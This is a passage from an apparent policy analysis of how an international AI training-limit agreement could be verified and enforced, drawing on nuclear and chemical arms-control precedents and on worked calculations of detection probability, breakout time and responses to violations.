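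The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that widens what a state must declare and where inspectors may go. A state has to report research, uranium mining, and the manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles, which may remain long after the equipment has gone. The agency can now look for undeclared work across a whole country, though inspectors still can't search any building they like. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force.

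An AI agreement could copy the wider declarations and short-notice inspections, but the wipe test has no good equivalent. That test works because enriched uranium leaves particles on the walls, and a training run leaves no such trace once the computers are gone. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) suggests that states build an incomplete system for AI early, with legal powers and precedents that would let them close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. The IAEA was able to expand its powers after Iraq partly because it already had inspectors and agreements in place.

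The Soviet Union hid a much larger programme. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then built a network of laboratories and factories called Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The West learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

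Tens of thousands of people worked on the Soviet programme, but many knew only their own part, and all had reason to fear the secret police. State A should therefore not assume that a large staff makes exposure certain.

Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz was discovered sooner. Iran began undeclared work on enrichment in 1985 and started building at Natanz around 2000. An Iranian opposition group exposed the site in August 2002, and satellite images helped outside analysts identify it. Iran argued that it did not yet have to declare the plant, because its older safeguards rules required it to do so only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. An AI agreement could prevent that argument by requiring states to declare data centres before construction begins.

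Iran built its next enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. American, British and French intelligence agencies had followed the project for some time before their governments announced it in September 2009, a few days after Iran told the IAEA about it. Construction had by then been under way for about three years, but enrichment did not begin until late 2011. Fordow is the most hopeful precedent for State A, because the agencies found the site before it could produce anything. State B's data centre would also take time to build, so State A could start looking long before day 1 of the training run.

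People often provided the breakthrough in these cases, and satellites worked best when analysts knew where to look. Satellites do sometimes find things first, as in July 2021, when an outside analyst revealed a field of Chinese missile silos under construction near Hami, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York. But rows of silos in a desert are far more distinctive than a data centre, which can look like any other industrial building.

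### Challenge inspections

If State A suspects a particular building, it can ask for a challenge inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, lets any member demand one at any site in another member's territory. The suspected state can't refuse, but the convention's 41-member Executive Council can block a request within 12 hours by a three-quarters vote. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country, and can take up to 108 hours after they arrive to let them inside the site. The host may also cover sensitive equipment and papers unrelated to the accusation.

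No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site, which could expose a spy. If the inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim to be innocent even if it has only moved the evidence. The accused state might also demand an inspection in return. Governments have preferred to raise their doubts privately or make public accusations without requesting an inspection, and the longer this lasts, the more hostile the first request will seem.

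A delay of 108 hours would matter less for a data centre than for a small chemical laboratory. State B could erase its disks in that time, but 20,000 chips, at eight per server, fill 2,500 servers, which together weigh over 300 tonnes. Inspectors watching the exits would almost certainly see anyone moving them out. The undeclared chips would be enough to prove a violation, even if the disks were blank.

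States could also make such visits routine. If each side could choose ten buildings a year without giving a reason, State A could visit several innocent buildings along with the one its informant had named, so the visit would not point to the informant. The two sides would have to agree on how large an area a request could cover, because State A might know the district but not the address. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, would let inspectors search up to 1,000 square kilometres. That is reasonable for a remote test site but would be very intrusive in a city.

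### What a search for buildings would miss

A search for undeclared data centres would miss some violations. Forbidden research into better training methods may need only small experiments on permitted chips, so State A would depend on interviews and informants to detect it.

Small further-training runs are almost as hard to find. At the speed assumed for State B's chips, 100 of them would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training in

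10^23 ÷ (100 × 4 × 10^14) = 2,500,000 seconds, or about 29 days.

They would draw 140 kilowatts, which is ordinary for a commercial building, and could sit in a shipping container.

State B could also put all 20,000 chips in a concealed hall at a declared site. Its million declared chips draw 1,400 MW, so even if they were spread evenly over ten sites, the extra 28 MW would raise one site's power use by only a fifth. Cooling towers seen from above would not be suspicious there. Baker and colleagues suggest checking data centres for hidden rooms, which would be easiest during construction. If State B ran the forbidden work on its declared chips instead, there would be no hidden room to find, and State A would have to rely on the meters and sampled records inside the data centres.

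## Calculating whether a violation would be found in time

State A could find State B's hidden data centre and still be too late. If the forbidden run has already finished, State B has the model's weights and can copy them to other places within hours. Verification therefore has to pass a test of timing. Let D be the time from the start of the cheating until State A detects it, R the time State A then needs to respond, and T the breakout time. The agreement protects State A only if

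D + R < T.

Better inspection shortens D, and a government that plans its response in advance shortens R. The terms of the agreement can lengthen T.

### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The IAEA starts from the time a state would need to turn each kind of nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb, which it calls the conversion time. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary gives these conversion times and goals for detecting a diversion:

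| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in pure compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The two columns roughly match, except at the top. A state that diverted plutonium metal could finish the bomb's parts in ten days, while inspectors who met their goal might take a month to notice. The conversion time doesn't include assembling the bomb, but the goals don't allow any time for a response either. The 2022 edition of the IAEA glossary keeps the same conversion times.

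The agency assumes the worst case, in which a state has already built and tested everything it needs, so it counts the conversion time from when the material disappears. An AI inspectorate that did the same would assume that State B's building was ready and its training code tested. It would then have only the length of the training run to find the site.

### The extra months in the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* says that before the deal, Iran would have needed two to three months. American officials said that compliance with the deal raised this to a year.

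Two limits together provided most of the extra time. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* explains that Iran could install only 6,104 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and use only 5,060 of them for enrichment. With fewer machines, Iran would enrich more slowly. It also had to keep its stock of low-enriched uranium below 300 kilograms, so any attempt to make a bomb would start with less of the enrichment already done.

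Jon Wolfsthal, a National Security Council official under President Obama, later wrote that the year was supposed to leave enough time "to generate an international response", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Inspectors were watching the declared plants and expected to notice a breakout there quickly, which would have left governments most of the year to act.

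The calculation assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, although American intelligence thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones, which specialists call a "sneak-out". It also covered only the time Iran needed to produce enough uranium for one bomb. Making the bomb itself would have taken about a year, according to the American estimate at the time, though Iran could have done much of that work while producing the uranium.

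The extra time disappeared after the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran gradually stopped observing the limits. By December 2020, the breakout time was three to four months, according to the Arms Control Association (2021). In March 2022, American officials said it could be as short as one week. They also said that a return to the deal would no longer restore the full year, because Iran had learned to run more advanced centrifuges. An AI agreement would have the same weakness, because a state's engineers would still know how to train a better model after the state handed over its chips.

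### The chance of finding State B's site

Suppose that State A's satellites, informants and other sources together give it a 15 per cent chance of finding State B's site in any month. The figure is illustrative, because nobody has measured the real one. State B escapes notice for one month with a chance of 0.85, for two months with a chance of 0.85 × 0.85, and so on. State A's chance of finding the site within t months is therefore

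P = 1 − 0.85^t.

The 145-day run lasts about 4.8 months, so State A has a 54 per cent chance of finding the site before the run ends. If State B must first spend twelve months building the data centre, and the site is just as easy to find during that time, State A has 16.8 months and its chance rises to 93 per cent.

If a response takes R months, State A has to find the site at least R months before the run ends:

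P = 1 − 0.85^(t − R).

If the response takes two months, State A's chance of finding the violation in time falls to 37 per cent when it has only the run to detect it, but only to 91 per cent when it also has the year of construction. These results depend heavily on the assumed 15 per cent a month. At 5 per cent, they would be 13 and 53 per cent.

State B would need more time after the run to test the model and put it to use, which would give State A a second chance. But State A would be unwise to rely on this, because once the run ends it can no longer prevent the model from existing, and State B may have hidden copies of the weights anywhere.

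Construction may also take less than the estimated 12 months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre takes 12 months, but that one developer completed a frontier facility in about four. State B needs only 28 megawatts, so it might well finish in four months or convert a building it already has.

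The formula's weakest assumption is that the months are independent. Whatever hid the site in March will probably still hide it in April. Suppose that half of all possible sites have some flaw, such as a disloyal engineer, that gives State A a 30 per cent chance of finding them each month, and that State A has no chance of finding the other half. The average chance in the first month is still 15 per cent. But State A's total chance of finding the site never rises above 50 per cent, however long State B takes, because State A can find only the flawed sites.

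| What State B has to do | Found before the run ends | Found at least two months before the end | The same, if State A can't find half of all sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out the run in a finished building | 54% | 37% | 32% |
| Build for 4 months, then carry out the run | 76% | 67% | 46% |
| Build for 12 months, then carry out the run | 93% | 91% | 50% |

The independence assumption causes little error over a few months, but it greatly overstates the benefit of a long search. In this example, if State A has found nothing after twelve months, there is a 99 per cent chance that the site is of the kind it can't find. State A's chance of finding the site in the thirteenth month is then 0.4 per cent.

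Combining several methods raises the same difficulty. Six independent methods, each with a 2.7 per cent chance a month, would give State A a monthly chance of about 15 per cent. Baker and colleagues describe their six layers of evidence as "largely independent". If the methods always succeeded or failed together, the monthly chance would be 2.7 per cent, and State A's chance of finding the site in time, counting the year of construction, would drop from 91 to 33 per cent.

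Dependence can also help State A. An unexplained order for chillers one month may show analysts where to point a satellite the next, so the chance of detection can rise as clues accumulate. State A would generally gain more by adding a different kind of source than by repeating a search that has already failed.

### When a shorter run is enough

Better training methods reduce the computation that State B needs. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold fall each year. At that rate, State B could wait a year and reach the same ability with a third of the FLOP. Its run would then take 48 days, and State A's chance of finding the site during the run would fall from 54 to 23 per cent. State A needs two months to respond, so even finding the site on the first day of the run would be too late. It would have to find the site during construction. If construction took twelve months, State A would still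 have an 85 per cent chance of finding the site in time.

This run would also stay below the training cap unless the parties lowered the cap each year. State B would be violating only the requirement to declare its chips.

State B could instead use the same improvement to build a smaller site. About 6,700 chips, drawing 9.3 megawatts, could do the work in the original 145 days. Clymer's program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images, and this site would be just below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that, as the computation needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips is the first safeguard to fail. Monitoring declared sites and tracking new chips hold up better, because inspectors can watch each chip however small the forbidden run becomes.

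The chance of detection depends heavily on the rate of improvement, which is uncertain. If the computation needed fell by only half in a year, the run would take 73 days and State A would have a 32 per cent chance of finding the site during it. If it fell tenfold, the run would take 15 days and the chance would be less than 8 per cent. Harack and colleagues assume rapid progress so that the checks they propose would still work if it happened.

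AI itself might speed up the search for better methods. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a pause between two rivals. For one scenario, Gan assumes that research goes ten times as fast with an AI system better than any human scientist as with one that has only automated machine learning engineering.

Research also needs chips for experiments, which limits what a secret project can achieve. In Gan's model, quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles its pace. By the same rule, State B's hidden project, with a fiftieth as many chips as its declared sites, would progress at about a seventh of their pace. But if the agreement allowed research into training methods, State B could develop them openly and hide only the final training run.

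Restricting that research would slow the fall in T, but inspectors would have to check that the restriction was being followed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for doing this. Some target covert projects, and others target declared laboratories, declared chips or the spread of dangerous knowledge.

A growing stock of chips also shortens the breakout. Gan considers a pause in which neither country improves its models, but both keep adding computing power. At the start, a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. After a year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Inspectors who could reliably find a secret project within ten months would therefore be fast enough at the start but too slow after a year. If the two countries had equal computing power, catching up would take only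 4.4 months even at the start of the pause.

Gan's figures are for an illustrative scenario, not for the United States and China. Gan also treats being overtaken as a serious loss in itself, though in the main example the leader, after resuming work, would still be first to build an AI system better than human scientists. Even so, an agreement that lets chip stocks grow should shorten its detection deadlines on a schedule.

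### How much detection deters

State A doesn't need to catch every violation if the risk of being caught persuades State B not to try. Game theorists study this choice as an inspection game. If State B would gain g by cheating undetected and lose L if caught in time, cheating doesn't pay when pL ≥ (1 − p)g. The chance of being caught in time, p, must therefore satisfy

p ≥ g/(g + L).

If State B would lose four times as much as it could gain (L = 4g), a 20 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. The IAEA's 2001 glossary calls that level "low" for its material accounting, and 90 per cent "high". If State B could gain twenty times as much as it would lose (g = 20L), State A needs about a 95 per cent chance of detection.

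If State A can detect a run only after the building is finished, its 37 per cent chance of finding it in time would deter State B only if the gain were less than about six tenths of the loss. Including a year of construction raises the chance to 91 per cent, which would deter State B until the gain reached about ten times the loss. Neither chance is enough if g = 20L, which requires about 95 per cent. To reach that, State A would need a monthly chance of detection of about 19 per cent with the year of construction, or 66 per cent without it.

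A decisive strategic advantage strains this system because it makes g very large and may let State B avoid L if State A finds out too late. A state that can impose its will on others need not fear their sanctions, so the calculation should treat late detection as no detection. If State B thought the gain was a hundred times the loss, State A would need a 99 per cent chance of catching it in time. State A could hardly prove that its inspectors were that good without showing State B how they worked.

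*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* is more hopeful. It borrows from cryptography the idea of a "covert adversary", an opponent who wants to keep any cheating secret. Inspectors don't have to make every forbidden computation impossible, because a high enough risk of exposure will deter such an opponent. This model is reasonable for a state tempted by a modest gain, but less so for one that expects to be beyond punishment by the time anyone exposes it.

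A detection chance high enough to deter a violation may still be too low to stop one. In Gan's example, secret development gains a government 0.7 if undetected and loses it 1.5 if caught, so deterrence requires a detection chance of 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or 32 per cent. At that level a careful government would comply. But if a reckless government cheated anyway, it would have a 68 per cent chance of succeeding. To reduce that to 10 per cent, inspectors would have to produce findings about six times as often.

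Even with enough inspection, Gan's model still allows an outcome in which both countries cheat because each expects the other to. The threatened response to cheating must also be believable. In Gan's model, that response is to resume AI development. But in a version where racing carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather stay paused than resume, so the threat would not be believable and no amount of monitoring would deter the other side.

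### Making the breakout longer

Negotiators can reduce the need for near-perfect detection by making a secret lead smaller or slower to build. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement is more stable if the first country to break it can't build a large lead. It also warns that if restrictions are built into chips, a country that has secretly prepared a way around them could start at once, while its rival is still working out how to unlock its own chips.

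The simplest way to lengthen a breakout is to leave the cheater with fewer chips. If accurate records kept State B's hidden stock to 2,000, its run would take almost four years. Its 1,000,000 declared chips are a harder problem, because if it expelled the inspectors, it could use them all openly and reach the cap in just under three days. For a breakout to take a year, as it would have under the Iran deal, State B could keep only about 7,900 chips, less than 1 per cent of what it has. It would be very unlikely to agree, because it uses the rest for ordinary work.

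State B could keep its chips if the agreement made them slow to redirect. If the connections between groups of chips were too weak for large-scale training, State B would have to rewire its data centres before starting. Scher and colleagues also mention placing important AI infrastructure in third countries that could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement.

The draft treaty also tries to prevent a state from escaping the limits by leaving legally. A withdrawing state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up its larger groups of chips under supervision. A state that intended to break out might ignore this duty, but its refusal would be an early warning. A fixed expiry date creates a similar danger. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that developers who don't expect a renewal could use the last months to prepare for faster development.

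Lower thresholds help by keeping permitted models further from dangerous ones. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train and the cap is only just below that. State B could legally train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP at a declared site, copy its weights to the hidden one and continue from there. The hidden chips would need to supply only the last tenth:

10^25 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 1,250,000 seconds, or about 14.5 days.

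With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the best permitted model would provide only 1 per cent of the computation, and the hidden chips would need about 143 days to supply the rest. The lower cap gives State A more time only if State B doesn't already have a stronger model.

For that reason an agreement might require states to delete their most capable models. Barnett and Scher discuss this together with dismantling chips and data centres, but think deletion would be difficult to verify. Wiping a disk or a computer's memory under supervision shows that one copy is gone, but is no evidence that State B didn't make another the week before.

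Nuclear accounting works because a kilogram of plutonium that arrives in one place must have left another, so a diversion leaves a gap in the totals. Copying a model leaves the original unchanged and creates no such gap. Inspectors could track copies of new models better if they controlled the data centre from the first day of training and monitored everything that left it, although they might still miss a slow leak. Nobody has a complete record of what left the data centres where developers trained models before an agreement.

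State A would be safer assuming that State B has kept every model it ever trained, and calculating the breakout time from the best of them. If that model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train, State B is 14.5 days from the dangerous level. With a 15 per cent chance of finding the site each month, State A has less than an 8 per cent chance of finding it in that time.

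## Judging the evidence and responding to a violation

If State A finds State B's hidden site in time, it still has to respond. In *After Detection – What?* (1961), the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that a state tempted to cheat considers the response as well as the risk of detection. It may cheat even if it is sure to be caught, as long as it expects to gain more from the violation than it will lose from the response.

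State B's belief about State A's resolve therefore matters as much as the quality of the inspectors. If State B expects State A to act on only half the violations it finds, a 91 per cent chance of being caught in time becomes a 45.5 per cent chance of being punished. Cheating is then worthwhile once the gain exceeds about five sixths of the loss, rather than about ten times.

### Why governments fail to respond

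In an earlier study for the American research institute RAND, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Iklé considers four consequences of a detected violation. World opinion may turn against the violator. The injured country may respond politically, take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or go further.

Iklé was pessimistic about most of these. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recounts that Iklé expected public outrage to fade because memories are short. He thought the injured government might value its long-term plans more than punishing one evasion. Sanctions would be hard to keep up, and would frighten a cautious violator more than an adventurous one. International organisations could help governments stay firm, but a violator could exploit the organisations' weaknesses.

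Military measures have a different problem. If State A responds to State B's secret run by resuming its own frontier training, it only returns to where it would have been without an agreement. State B therefore gains if its cheating goes undetected and is no worse off if it is caught. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter State B, State A must be ready to spend more and compete harder than it would have without the agreement. That is hard to justify to voters who supported the agreement as a way to avoid both.

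A government can also argue about a violation instead of responding to it. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator who advised on the SALT negotiations, complained that the debate over Soviet violations was full of quibbling over technical and legal trivia. He thought the real issue was the state of American forces after two decades of arms control.

### What an alarm is worth

Governments sometimes have a better reason to hesitate, which is that the alarm may be false. Suppose, as an illustration, that State A checks State B every month and that State B cheats in 5 per cent of months. The check raises an alarm in 90 per cent of the months with cheating and in 10 per cent of the innocent ones. In 1,000 months there would be 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, so the chance that an alarm means cheating is

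(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.045 ÷ 0.14, or about 32 per cent.

The check is fairly accurate, yet two alarms in three are false, because innocent months are so much more common.

A second check of the same quality helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If it also raises an alarm, the chance of cheating rises to 81 per cent. If it doesn't, the chance falls back to 5 per cent, where it was before either check. But if State A waits for both alarms before it acts, it will miss 19 per cent of the months with cheating instead of 10 per cent.

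The two checks may not be independent. A clerk who mislabelled a permitted job could trigger false alarms in both the power accounts and the sample of recomputed work. If an innocent cause of the first alarm has a 50 per cent chance of also triggering the second, the probability of cheating when both alarms go off is only 46 per cent.

The answer also depends on what State A believed beforehand. An official who thought State B cheated in 1 per cent of months would put the chance of cheating at 8 per cent after one alarm, while a colleague who started at 30 per cent would put it at 79 per cent. A second independent alarm would raise their estimates to 45 and 97 per cent. Both could reason correctly and still disagree about whether to act. Some officials would start with a high figure. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent dismissed an AI pause by saying "the Chinese won't pause", as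 quoted by the Center for American Progress, an American think tank.

Even solid evidence of an act may leave its purpose unclear. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution warns in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that a country attacked by an autonomous system might struggle to tell an accident from an order. A secret training run could also be the work of a company that had deceived its own government. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* says that neither Washington nor Beijing trusts the other to judge "intent". Negotiators can avoid part of this problem by making each state responsible for every large group of AI chips on its territory, regardless of who runs it or why.

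### Who decides that a state has broken the rules

A state that judges the evidence alone can act quickly and use secret intelligence, but it may not convince anyone else. According to Roberts, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and South-East Asia, but failed to persuade many friendly governments. Some of them concluded that American evidence was unreliable. Roberts adds that governments may find it easier to dispute the evidence than to join in punishing the violator.

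A bilateral commission lets the two sides discuss secret details in private. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to handle questions about their first nuclear arms agreements, and the INF Treaty had a similar body. These commissions can clear up honest misunderstandings, but they can't find a state guilty of a violation, because the accused state has half the votes. An American defense secretary, quoted by Roberts, called the 1972 commission "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept".

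An international agency's finding would carry more weight with other countries. The IAEA makes such findings for nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) makes them for chemical weapons. AMC Insights (2026) favours a new AI inspectorate modelled on the OPCW, which works closely with industry, over adding AI to the IAEA's duties. It predicts staffing problems because AI companies would pay inspectors more. The OPCW already loses expertise through its seven-year limit on employment. Inspection procedures would also need continual revision because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, whereas the 1997 chemical weapons rules still largely work.

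An agency has little power to punish a great power. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China can each veto a resolution there. Members who don't feel threatened by a violation may also do little about it. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, compare four violations and conclude that bilateral agreements are generally easier to enforce. The only case that ended in peaceful compliance was also the only purely bilateral one. This is thin evidence, because a single case can't show whether having only two parties made the difference.

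The body that judges the evidence doesn't have to decide the response. A small technical panel, with members from State A, State B and a third country, could report within a fixed number of days whether undeclared chips were present. Each government would then decide for itself what to do. The United States and China would have to build even this from very little, since they lack the bureaucratic machinery to develop and carry out AI agreements, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

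### Responses short of force

How sure State A needs to be depends on what it means to do. Let q be the chance that State B has really cheated, H the harm that a response would prevent if it has, and C the harm that the same response would do if it has not. The response is worthwhile if

q > C ÷ (C + H).

If privately questioning State B would do a twentieth as much harm when B is innocent as it might prevent when B is guilty, State A should ask whenever q is above about 5 per cent, and a single alarm is more than enough to reach that level. If leaving the agreement over a false alarm would do four times as much harm as leaving over a real violation would prevent, State A should leave only when q is above 80 per cent, which two independent alarms barely reach. These ratios are illustrative, but they show why a government should have mild responses ready as well as severe ones.

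Time matters as much as certainty. If State A gets its first alarm on day 60 of State B's 145-day run, 85 days remain before the run ends.

**A private query** takes a few days. State A describes what it has seen and asks for an explanation, without making a public accusation that State B would feel bound to deny. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September might carry such questions. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has also proposed a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times. But a guilty state would learn from the query that it has been careless somewhere, and could move evidence before replying. State A should set a deadline for the reply and have its inspection request ready.

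**A challenge inspection** could put inspectors inside the building within about five days of the request, if the agreement copied the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable. The inspection fails if State A names the wrong building or State B refuses entry. A refusal matters less if the agreement treats it as a violation, because State A then does not need to prove what was inside.

**An agreed correction** is the only one of the six responses that directly ends the run. State B could switch off the chips within hours, then register or surrender them under supervision. It may instead offer half-measures, such as a pause in return for concessions. By day 60 it has a partly trained model, with 41 per cent of the planned computation complete. If it keeps a copy, it can finish the run elsewhere in 85 days.

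If State B took a week to answer the query, five days to admit inspectors and a day to switch off the chips, and a panel spent two weeks on its finding, the process would take 27 days. An alarm on day 60 would leave ample time, but one after day 118 would be too late. This schedule also depends on State B's cooperation.

**Suspending matching obligations** needs no cooperation. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, one party's material breach of a bilateral treaty lets the other suspend it wholly or in part. A material breach includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. State A could announce within a day that it would no longer observe the training cap. Suspending the cap may cancel State B's advantage, but it also brings back the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. If State A fears that race, it may not carry out a threat to suspend. If State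 A suspends inspections too, State B will probably do the same, and State A will no longer be able to inspect the million declared chips.

**A chip cut-off and economic sanctions** are likely to be too slow. A ban on new sales doesn't stop State B from using the 20,000 chips it already has, and sanctions may take years to hurt a large economy. A threat to cut off chips is also weaker against a government that already does without the best ones. American export controls already restrict China's access to advanced chips, and in September the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the controls were not part of the proposed AI talks, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. Sanctions would work better if the agreement had first given State B chips or trade that it wanted to keep.

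**Withdrawal** ends the agreement. The main American–Soviet missile treaties required six months' notice, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires twelve. If State A gave six months' notice on the first day of the run, State B would still finish more than a month before the notice period ended. Withdrawal also frees State B to use its million declared chips for the run. It punishes State B only if State B valued the agreement more than what it gained by cheating.

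A government that could not get an agreed correction, and found everything else too slow, might turn to sabotage.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles so that each side would remain vulnerable to the other's retaliation. A nationwide defence would need very large radars, which take years to build, and a radar deep inside the country could help direct that defence. The treaty therefore allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward", in the text quoted by the State Department.

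In the summer of 1983, the United States discovered a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) says an American satellite photographed it on a routine sweep. The site was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and the radar faced north-east across Soviet territory. Its receiver building eventually stood about 82 metres tall.

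The Soviet government had not expected to hide the Krasnoyarsk radar. According to former officials cited by Koch and colleagues, planners first chose a legal site at Norilsk in the far north, but building on permafrost would have been difficult and expensive. They knew that building at Krasnoyarsk would break the treaty, but doubted that the United States would treat this as more than a technical violation. Iklé had described this kind of violator, which is not deterred by detection because it expects a weak response.

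When American delegates raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, the Soviet side replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space and that nobody could judge it until it was working. The first claim was implausible because the radar pointed towards the horizon. In an internal note, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev (1986) conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty. A Soviet policy paper of November 1987, *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, made a counter-charge about a new American radar at Thule in Greenland.

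Gorbachev offered several compromises, including turning the site into an international centre for space research, but the United States insisted on demolition. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the American delegation to a 1988 review of the treaty maintained that the meeting could not end satisfactorily without a firm commitment to take the radar down.

Washington was less consistent about consequences. In March 1987 President Reagan called compliance with past agreements an essential condition for new ones, and nine months later he signed the INF Treaty. His national security adviser, Colin Powell, wrote in a *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (Powell) that Reagan's advisers were split over whether to declare a material breach. The Defense Department wanted to, partly to prepare for ending the treaty, and the State Department opposed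 it. Reagan never declared one.

In September 1989 Gorbachev promised to dismantle the radar without conditions. The next month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that building it had been "an open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He also called it a blunder that had made Washington wary of further agreements, according to the same newspaper's *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). By February 1993, workers had reduced the receiver building from 19 storeys to five. The treaty remained in force until 2002, when the United States withdrew for unrelated reasons.

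Koch and colleagues give most of the credit to American persistence and the rest to Gorbachev. That order is debatable, because persistence had achieved little until a Soviet leader wanted better relations with the West and lower military spending. In 2001, Roberts also found few cases in which a violator had returned to compliance without a change of regime. But much of the radar would probably have stayed if the United States had accepted one of the earlier compromises.

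### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, but its ban on ground-launched missiles, which began at a range of 500 kilometres, remained in force. Koch and colleagues note that ten years of inspections after the last missiles were destroyed had seemed ample when the two sides signed. In the decade after inspections ended, Russia developed a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729.

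Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained in 2018 how Russia had disguised the tests. Russia first fired the missile from a fixed launcher to a range of more than 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to a range of less than 500 kilometres. Each test could look legal on its own, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

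The United States raised its concerns privately in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014. To protect its sources, it did not publicly name the missile until late 2017. Russia denied any violation and said the Americans had not given it enough detail to identify the missile. The treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017 without resolving the dispute. Russia also accused the United States of violations, chiefly claiming that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

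After the United States named the 9M729 missile, Russia admitted that it existed but said its range was 480 kilometres. In January 2019 Russia showed journalists and foreign officers a launcher and a missile canister. The United States and its main allies stayed away, arguing that nobody could tell a missile's range by looking at a display. By then Russia had deployed the missile with several units.

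The United States escalated its response in steps. In December 2017 it restricted exports to two Russian companies involved with the missile and began research on a ground-launched missile of its own. A year later it declared a material breach and gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. In February 2019 both countries suspended their obligations, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres.

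### Why only one violator gave way

Anyone with a good satellite picture could see where the radar stood and which way it faced, and could later watch it come down. A missile's range depends on its fuel, engine and design, which an observer can't see from outside, so Russia could keep disputing the facts in a way that the Soviet Union could not. Destroying the missiles would also have been harder to confirm, because Russia could have hidden some and the treaty's inspectors had left long before.

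The state of the weapons also mattered. The radar never came into operation, so the United States lost little by waiting six years. Russia had working missiles in the field, so giving them up would have meant losing a military capability.

The governments also had different aims in the two cases. Gorbachev hoped to gain more from new agreements than from the radar. President Putin had complained since 2007 that the INF Treaty bound Russia while its neighbours built the banned missiles. President Trump had a similar complaint about China, which had never joined the treaty and had a large force of these missiles. Neither Putin nor Trump was willing to give up much to save the treaty. These aims probably explain the different outcomes better than diplomatic technique does, since the United States used quiet talks, a commission and public accusations in both cases.

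Like the radar, a half-built data centre is a large object that is useless until finished, and inspectors can confirm its removal. Once the run is over, however, State B's position is closer to Russia's in 2019. State A also can't wait as long as Washington did over Krasnoyarsk, because State B could have completed its 145-day run about fifteen times in the six years between the radar's discovery and Gorbachev's promise to dismantle it.

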